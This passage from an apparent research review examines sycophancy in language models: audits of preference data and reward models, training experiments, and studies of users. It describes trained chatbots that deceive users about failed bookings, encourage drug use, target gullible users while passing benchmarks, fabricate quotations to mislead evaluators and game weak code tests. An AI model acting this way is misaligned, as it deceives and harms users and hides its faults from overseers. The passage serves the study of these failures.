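| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
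| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties in agreeability are the most common result in all three datasets. When the two answers differed in agreeability, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because fewer of its pairs are ties.

The positive margins on valid factual claims suggest that much of this preference is for agreement with people who are right. Raters also disliked answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. When only one answer in a pair had this fault, Chatbot Arena voters chose it 26% of the time, and raters in the other two datasets chose it about 40% of the time. A dataset can therefore favour agreeable answers partly because its raters penalise needless correction.

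Unwarranted agreement had a smaller advantage. Preferred answers agreed inappropriately more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But in at least 80% of pairs, both answers had this fault or neither did, so those pairs can't show which kind of answer raters prefer. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the inappropriately agreeing answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The 58% for HH-RLHF is close to the 56% that the 2023 regression implied for the same dataset, although the two methods measure different things.

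Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for validation is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well, but the averages obscure an important exception in Chatbot Arena, where the margin on invalid moral claims (+23.4) is well above the margin on valid factual ones. An invalid moral claim might be a user's one-sided account of a quarrel, and validating it could make the quarrel worse. Some margins may be imprecise because the audit reports them for any group of more than 100 comparisons, but a 20-point difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is hard to attribute to imprecision alone.

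Raters' preference for agreement also varied with how much damage wrongful agreement could do. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points on claims where the potential damage was small to 16.3 points where it was serious. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. If a developer trained a model only on votes like those in Chatbot Arena, agreement would be rewarded most where wrongful agreement could do the most damage. The preference was also stronger when users sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled.

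The grader is a source of error. When two other language models graded many of the same pairs, all three graders found a positive overall margin in every dataset. But any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54–61% of the pairs that all three had graded. Random grading errors tend to shrink a margin, so raters' real preference could be somewhat stronger than the table suggests. A bias shared by the graders could distort the margin in either direction.

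Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a similar result from *ELEPHANT* (2026), in which Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined four preference datasets. Social sycophancy was significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, but the differences were small. The measure used in *ELEPHANT* counts excessive validation whether or not the user has a fact wrong.

### What reward models score highly

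A reward model averages out individual choices and can score answers that no rater has seen, so it needs its own audit. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a hint from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer, or a challenge to the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

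In this test, agreement outscored correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they offered a hint. It was similar for all three reward models, so greater size did not remove the problem within this range. Correction scored higher on the other 60–70%, so these reward models discouraged sycophancy more often than they encouraged it.

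The two sets of answers differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. The supportive instructions told the model to justify the user's answer and never admit that it might be wrong, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may favour this style, but did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts are also poor tests of false belief. One example in the paper asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, though the question has no factually correct answer.

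These problems make the 30–40% figure uncertain, but they don't fully explain the gaps. The gaps predicted how a different language model would drift under best-of-N, and that model had answered without either set of instructions, so the gaps do carry over to ordinary answers. The team also found that a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version before it, although comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of rewarding agreement from the effects of the rest of the training.

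In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Anthropic reward model for a broader kind of harm. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads users to form false beliefs about reality, or to make value judgments or take actions that do not reflect their own values. To find prompts that might lead to disempowering answers, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which users, for example, asked the chatbot to confirm a claim or tell them what to do. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, selected among them.

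Using a standard reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it much. To show how far selection could have moved the rate, the researchers also tested two artificial reward models, one that always selected a disempowering answer where it could and one that always avoided them. Claude.ai users had given conversations with disempowering potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a reward model trained only on their reactions might have performed worse.

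A flat average could mean that disempowerment has no effect on the reward model's scores, or that the model favours disempowering answers on some prompts and penalises them on others, as the open reward models did with agreement. The grader was also noisy. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes treated identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". The researchers chose the prompts for their tendency to draw bad answers, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

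### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. The feature Sharma and colleagues used in 2023 includes agreement with correct beliefs and respect for genuine preferences. In the 2026 disempowerment test, directly answering a user who asks for a moral verdict counts as disempowering, while refusing or asking about the user's own values does not. Some users would reasonably want the direct answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues judge whether the claim deserved agreement, so their figure for inappropriate agreement is much smaller than their figure for agreeability.

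Whether raters wrote the prompts themselves may also matter. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why someone might prefer an answer that endorses a false belief. The answer may seem kinder to the user, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may share the belief and think the answer is right. They use the second reason to conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a misconception then judges the answer that corrects it. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and did not test it.

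The differences between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF partly fit the conjecture. Unlike the HH-RLHF workers, Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. The two groups rewarded agreement almost equally on valid factual claims, where there is no misconception to share. On invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena voters may have been defending their own conduct or opinions, their margin for agreement was 20 points higher than the HH-RLHF workers'.

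When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, Chatbot Arena voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 3.5, while HH-RLHF workers favoured the more agreeable one by 6.7. People who ask for criticism of their own ideas may value it more than a paid worker who imagines being in their place. If so, writing the prompt makes raters more responsive to what they hoped to hear, which is not always agreement.

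The datasets also differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right. Chatbot Arena contains more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and has the largest share of defensive users among the three. More than 90% of HH-RLHF interactions include a factual claim, while Community Alignment has more questions about morality and how people see themselves. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would need to show the same answers to the author of each prompt and to independent raters.

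Community Alignment's small margin is also hard to attribute to one cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a project designed to study differences in values may have led annotators to judge more reflectively. Language does not seem to explain the margin, which was only 0.7 points among the English-language examples. The annotators did not uniformly dislike agreement either. Those in the United States favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, but the less agreeable one by 14.2 points on contested claims that users made about themselves.

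### From labels to trained behaviour

These findings do not show what a chatbot would learn from the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the choices they audited, although they did run a separate training experiment with written rubrics. They point out that raters could have good reasons to prefer agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, yet a reward model trained on those choices could still learn that agreement is good in general. It would then favour agreement with false claims even if the raters had not. A reward model that learned to recognise false claims might instead avoid the bias that some raters showed.

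Even a small margin in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose raters chose the agreeing answer to the muscle-and-fat question 58% of the time, the rate for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.32. An ideal RLHF procedure would then raise agreement from 30% to 37% at $\beta = 1$ and to about 60% at $\beta = 4$. If raters chose the agreeing answer 50% of the time, as in Community Alignment, agreement would stay at 30%. This is only an illustration, because it applies an average over many prompts to a single one, but it shows why an audit can't rule out a large effect unless the optimisation pressure is known.

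Training on preference data can make a chatbot agree with users more often even if raters don't value agreement itself. Suppose raters preferred agreeable answers only because they were longer. A regression like the one from 2023 would attribute the preference to length and find no effect of agreement. But if the chatbot's own agreeing answers were also longer, training on those choices would still make it agree more often, because by the covariance theorem the effect depends on which behaviours occur together with high reward, whatever the cause. If its agreeing answers were shorter, the same data could make it agree less. An audit of old comparisons therefore predicts the effect of training only to the extent that the new model's answers resemble the ones people compared. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and neither model is necessarily similar to the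 one being trained.

Public audits also cover only part of what developers use. Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often rely on much larger reward models and on private data. Developers combine preference scores with other rewards, which may strengthen or offset a preference for agreement. In the Claude 2 results, sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed to it.

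Some sycophancy also depends on the context a model is given after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test messages, each designed to get a chatbot to endorse a doubtful claim. They repeated the test with added context, such as a one-paragraph profile of the user or a long earlier conversation. A profile that matched the user, placed directly before the message, had the largest effect. It raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate.

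That rise of 7.0 points can't be compared in size with the margins in the preference data, because it measures a change in a model's answers, while the margins measure which answers people chose. The profiles and messages were also synthetic, and real profiles usually give weaker clues about what a user wants to hear. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can become more sycophantic without further training. It doesn't show whether earlier training on people's preferences taught the models to use a profile to guess what the user would like to hear.

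## Training experiments: what models learn when rewarded for approval

An audit can show that raters or reward models favour agreement, but finding out what a model learns from that requires a training experiment. Researchers have trained models using simulated thumbs up, the choices of simulated customers and voters, reward models fitted to human votes, and scores from a language model told to value traits such as empathy. The results range from a chatbot that recommends heroin to a rise of three percentage points in unwarranted agreement. Much of the difference seems to come from how strongly each reward favoured the harmful answer.

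### Simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and trained it on the reactions of simulated users. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need two answers to the same prompt. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and another language model supplied their ratings. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They repeated this with the updated model until user satisfaction stopped rising.

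The conversations took place in four settings. In the first, a therapy-like setting, users described a temptation such as drinking, theft or violence, and gave high ratings if the chatbot supported it. The original model gave sensible advice, but the trained one told a chef with a past heroin overdose that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea.

In the second setting, users asked political questions that hinted at their own views. The chatbot learned to agree emphatically with those views, however extreme. When one user suggested that political change sometimes needs violence, the chatbot praised Stalin for crushing his opponents.

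The third setting was a booking service in which the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error message and gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. It behaved much like the theoretical assistant that hides failed installations, except that it learned the deception in training instead of having it written into the example.

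In the fourth setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, and told the chatbot afterwards what they had done. The researchers made the risky choice feel good, which raised the later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. It assured a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medication wouldn't make a huge difference.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the original model rarely did anything harmful and KTO finds new behaviour only through random sampling. The change was fast partly because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. If every round tripled the odds of a harmful answer, a behaviour found in one answer in a thousand would reach 69% after seven rounds. When the researchers gave models a private space to reason before answering, the reasoning mostly justified whatever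 training had rewarded.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did. Each conversation began with a stored profile of the user, and the susceptible users' profiles described different character traits from everyone else's. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful wishes in the susceptible group and gave the other users appropriate advice. In one pair of test conversations, a man called Mateo described losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the chatbot praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes. When his profile described him as gullible, the chatbot told him his wife needed to be more submissive.

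The theory predicts this result because ideal RLHF reweights the possible answers to each prompt separately, and the profile is part of the prompt. The disapproval of 98% of users therefore doesn't protect the other 2% if the model can tell them apart. In further tests, where half the users were susceptible, the model could distinguish the groups by arbitrary traits, subtle differences in the opening message or just the user's second message, though less reliably in some tests.

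Developers who relied on standard benchmarks could easily miss such harm. The researchers tested their models on two of the sycophancy tests from Anthropic's 2023 study, and on a test of whether a model continues text with toxic language. Higher scores are worse:

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
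| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

On the benchmarks, sycophancy in answers rose by seven points in the therapy model and nine in the political one. But the model that lied about bookings scored the same as before training, the one that steered people towards risky choices scored better than before, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored almost the same. The researchers had expected the tests to detect more, because the harmful behaviour often carried over from one setting to another, but the benchmark questions include neither failed bookings nor profiles of gullible users. The team's attempts to prevent the harm with safety data and filters only partly worked.

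### How realistic the simulated users are

Williams and colleagues argue that some real people would reward these behaviours, though they don't present their simulated users as typical. Such people might want validation, judge too early, be unable to see what the chatbot did or deliberately try to corrupt it. The 2% result strengthens this argument, since a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn the behaviours.

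The booking setting is the most convincing. Users can't see the hidden error message, so even a careful one might thank the chatbot for a reservation that doesn't exist. The complaint would come days later, probably in a different conversation. The therapy setting depends much more on the choices of the researchers, who decided that susceptible users would reward encouragement and gave them profiles with lines such as "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". A real chatbot's memory would seldom contain such a clear label, although it might contain weaker clues. In the setting with risky actions, the reward depends on the harmful choice going well at first. That is plausible for skipping a tablet with unpleasant side effects but less so for gambling, where many people lose straight away.

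Real feedback is also much scarcer. Every simulated conversation received a rating, whereas about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a Love reaction. If 2% of users were susceptible and reacted at that rate, 2 messages in 100,000 would get a Love reaction from a susceptible user, and only some of those messages would be harmful. But a service that sent 100 million messages a day would still get 2,000 of these reactions.

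The researchers did not test their method on real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems. Conversations in the main experiments had at most two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models didn't become significantly more harmful. The experiment shows that a small model readily learns manipulation if the reward favours it, but it can't show how often thumbs up from real users reward manipulation.

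### Winning over customers, voters and followers

A less contrived reward produced smaller and less consistent effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The models wrote two messages about each of 1,024 items. A simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience's instructions did not favour dishonesty, and the researchers prompted the models to be truthful.

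The trained models usually won more comparisons. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o compared the posts with the source articles and flagged disinformation in 4.8% of them, up from 1.7% for the original model. That is an increase of 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Most other changes were smaller. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, and the share of Qwen's campaign statements containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2%. Some of the faults were also minor. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

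Selection alone probably doesn't explain the largest increase. Choosing between two messages can at most double the rate of a rare fault, even if the faulty message is always chosen. For Qwen's posts, that limit would be about 3.3%, but the observed rate was 4.8%, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the model in other ways too, or that chance played a part.

Popularity and harm didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular, but disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Harm fell in 2 of 20 comparisons when the researchers described the simulated audience through life stories, and in 7 of 20 when they used age, income and similar facts instead. With the second audience, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements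 didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The harm rates are imprecise. The researchers checked each of the five tests GPT-4o graded against human judgment on only 20 examples, and the test for harmful encouragement missed four of the ten cases that people had flagged. They ran the tests three times on the same messages, which shows how much the grader varied but not how much the results would change if they trained the model again. The highest absolute rates, 23–30% of campaign statements, are for populist language, which is a debatable measure of harm.

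Human participants confirmed that one of El and Zou's models had become more persuasive, preferring the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But El and Zou didn't examine whether false claims had helped it win. They acknowledge that real customers could recognise and punish fabrications, so training on customers' feedback might reduce the harm.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

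In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had human evaluators judge models before and after training to test whether RLHF can mislead real people. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answer. For this task, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgments of similar arguments. A second model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest of a problem's tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

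Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. All of them earned more for correct judgments. The evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were scarcely more correct than before:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments | Wrong outputs accepted |
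|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the mistakes. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, it produced code that was hard to read but passed the tests the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

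A later check of the code casts doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to their first few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it because it wasn't given the story. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

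Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models enough of the story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

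Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This is only partly convincing, because a hurried reader can still look up a suspicious quotation, as the evaluators in the study could, but a reward model without the story can't check anything. The story experiments therefore show what happens when the reward model sees far too little, and are weaker evidence about RLHF under ordinary conditions.

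The programming result is better supported. The software also cut roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model still answered 28% of the questions wrongly, and those answers could be more persuasive than the original model's mistakes.

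### Rewarding supportiveness and warmth

Developers can also encourage agreement by accident when they describe what a good answer should be like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this at Meta by training Llama 3.2 3B on scores from a language model that judged answers against written rubrics. They began with about 3,600 values that people or chatbots had expressed in real conversations and chose 20 that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The prompt for Claude Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

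Training sampled several answers to each prompt and pushed the model towards those that scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test messages, against 36.93% for those trained to suppress it. The gap averaged 2.95 percentage points and ran in the same direction for all 20 values. A model trained with a neutral rubric did so on 37.89% of messages, so about two-thirds of the gap came from emphasising the values and the rest from suppressing them. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

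The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. It was still growing when training ended, so longer training might have widened it further. But the team had selected the values to produce the effect. When they used 20 randomly chosen values instead, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment also used only one small model and test messages designed to draw out sycophancy. It shows that a well-meant rubric can reward too much agreement, but it doesn't show that most rubrics do.

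Training for warmth can have a similar effect without a judge or a reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. Their instructions for the rewriting were to reassure the user, use informal language, validate the user's feelings and keep every factual detail the same. The trained models still became less accurate and more sycophantic. *Nature* published the study in 2026 with a softer title, which says that training for warmth "can" have these effects.

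Some increase in measured sycophancy would be unsurprising, because the instructions asked for emotional validation, which many tests count as sycophancy. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, since the rewritten answers were meant to be as accurate as the originals. A developer who chose warm example answers because users like them could therefore make a model less reliable during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

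### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy. The researchers studied three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The developers had released a copy of each model after each main stage of training, so the researchers could measure sycophancy before and after preference training, which used DPO or a related method.

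They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The opinion test, which Perez and colleagues had developed, measures how often it sides with the user's views on politics, philosophy and language research. *ELEPHANT* covers validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing when people ask for advice. All scores are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy:

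| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
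| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| *ELEPHANT* | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| *ELEPHANT* | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was only 0.3 points. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training.

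The results differed between model families in ways the averages don't show. Preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic on all three tests but did not make SmolLM3 more sycophantic on any of them. Tülu 3 became 7.2 points more likely to side with the user's opinions, but less likely to give up a correct answer. The covariance condition allows for such differences.

The 92% figure also makes some changes look smaller than they are. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level before preference training and 42.0 points above it afterwards, an increase of about a fifth. The opinion test and *ELEPHANT* also count some agreement and tact that may be harmless. SycEval measures a clearer fault, abandoning a correct answer, and preference training improved two of the three models on that test.

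Training that didn't reward approval sometimes had a larger effect than training that did. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by 2.2 points during preference training and by 11.7 points in the last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished sycophantic choices from non-sycophantic ones, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three model families, chosen answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than rejected ones, so the preference data rewarded sycophancy to some degree. But the fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly in two of the three families, contained 7 to 43 times as many examples, and included the four datasets that activated it most in every family. The number of examples doesn't show how much each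 stage contributed, because preference training pushes directly towards one answer and away from another. The researchers treat the measurements as suggestive, not as proof of cause.

### Labels, live feedback and larger models

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences, but their experiment can't fully separate the two. Language models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. If those models had learned to flatter from human ratings, the open models could have picked up the habit by imitating them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and, as a first check, measured a public dataset of human preferences. It activated the sycophancy pattern less than the fine-tuning data did. This is slight evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't show what the models that wrote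 the data had learned.

A further problem is that the developers of these open models relied heavily on language models, rather than people, to decide which answers were better. GPT-4o, for example, rated the answers for Tülu 3. The study therefore tests preference training as developers of small open models practise it, but offers only indirect evidence about human raters, who may reward agreement more or less than a language model does.

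The findings don't readily extend to live user feedback either. DPO on a fixed dataset can reinforce only the differences between answers already in it. In the thumbs-up experiment, users instead rated the latest model's answers, so an occasional lie about a booking could earn a good rating and become more common in the next round. Real users also judge answers to their own questions, and the model may know something about the users. Yang and colleagues' three tests would probably miss harm aimed at 2% of users, much as the standard benchmarks did for the therapy chatbot. Nothing suggests the open models behave this way, though.

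The models in all three families are also small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model with more factual knowledge may start with less sycophancy for preference training to amplify, but it may also be better at predicting what a user wants to hear. Some forms of sycophancy did increase during reinforcement learning in Claude 2, a much more capable model for its time.

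## Experiments on people: whether users prefer answers that harm them

Most of the training experiments used a language model in place of the person the chatbot was meant to please. To find out whether people like answers that harm them, researchers have to measure both how much participants like an answer and how it affects them. Such studies can provide evidence on three claims: that users prefer a flattering answer, that the answer harms them, and that they would still prefer it if they knew about the harm. Several experiments support the first claim. Support for the second depends on what researchers compared the flattering answer with, and there is only a little evidence on the third.

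### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 3,027 open requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had ruled against the writer in all 2,000 posts. A language model graded the answers, and the team calculated the share of approvals among answers that took a clear side.

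The models sided with the writer on 51% of the forum posts. They approved of 47% of the harmful acts, including a plan to copy a former supervisor's signature onto some work. On the open requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often.

The paper's headline figure, that AI approved of users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points. The chart for the advice requests labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, and gives the average as 48, which puts the models' approval rate at about 87%, more than twice that of the human advisers. A relative increase of 49% would put it at about 58%. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean account of the study, also reads the figure as percentage points, and reports that the highest-scoring model approved 94% of the time, 55 points above people.

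Chatbots are not always wrong to approve more often than people do, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge for everyday requests. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbots' advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit overall, including on effectiveness. The forum posts are better evidence of sycophancy, because other people had read the same account and found the writer at fault.

### Advice about a quarrel

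Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, and registered their analyses in advance. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes taken from the forum. They read either a reply that endorsed their conduct or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

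The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, claimed source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
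| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser's competence and integrity more. The group whose judgement moved furthest from the crowd's therefore also rated its adviser more highly. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

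Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants rated advice lower when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes than for the live chats. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had already judged the participant to be in the wrong, so a weaker wish to apologise is reasonable evidence of worse judgement. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have owed no apology. The main measure was also what people said they intended to do just after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether they later apologised or what happened to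 the relationship. The fall of 0.49 points was about 10% of the critical group's average, which implies that people who had used the sycophantic chatbot still averaged roughly 4.4 out of 7, slightly on the side of making amends.

### Harm compared with what

In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave every participant either approval or disapproval, with no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference in people's willingness to make amends came from the sycophantic chatbot weakening it and how much from the critical one strengthening it.

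Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a language model strip affirming phrases from ordinary answers. In one experiment, 1,099 people talked to the sycophantic or the neutral version and then considered conflicts with other people. The sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerned willingness to apologise, but it suggests that criticism may have produced a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

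Political opinions show a similar pattern. In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people talk briefly with chatbots about one of four political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in this research. A more extreme opinion is not necessarily worse, but the rise in certainty is easier to call a harm, since a short conversation with a chatbot that agrees with you gives little reason for it.

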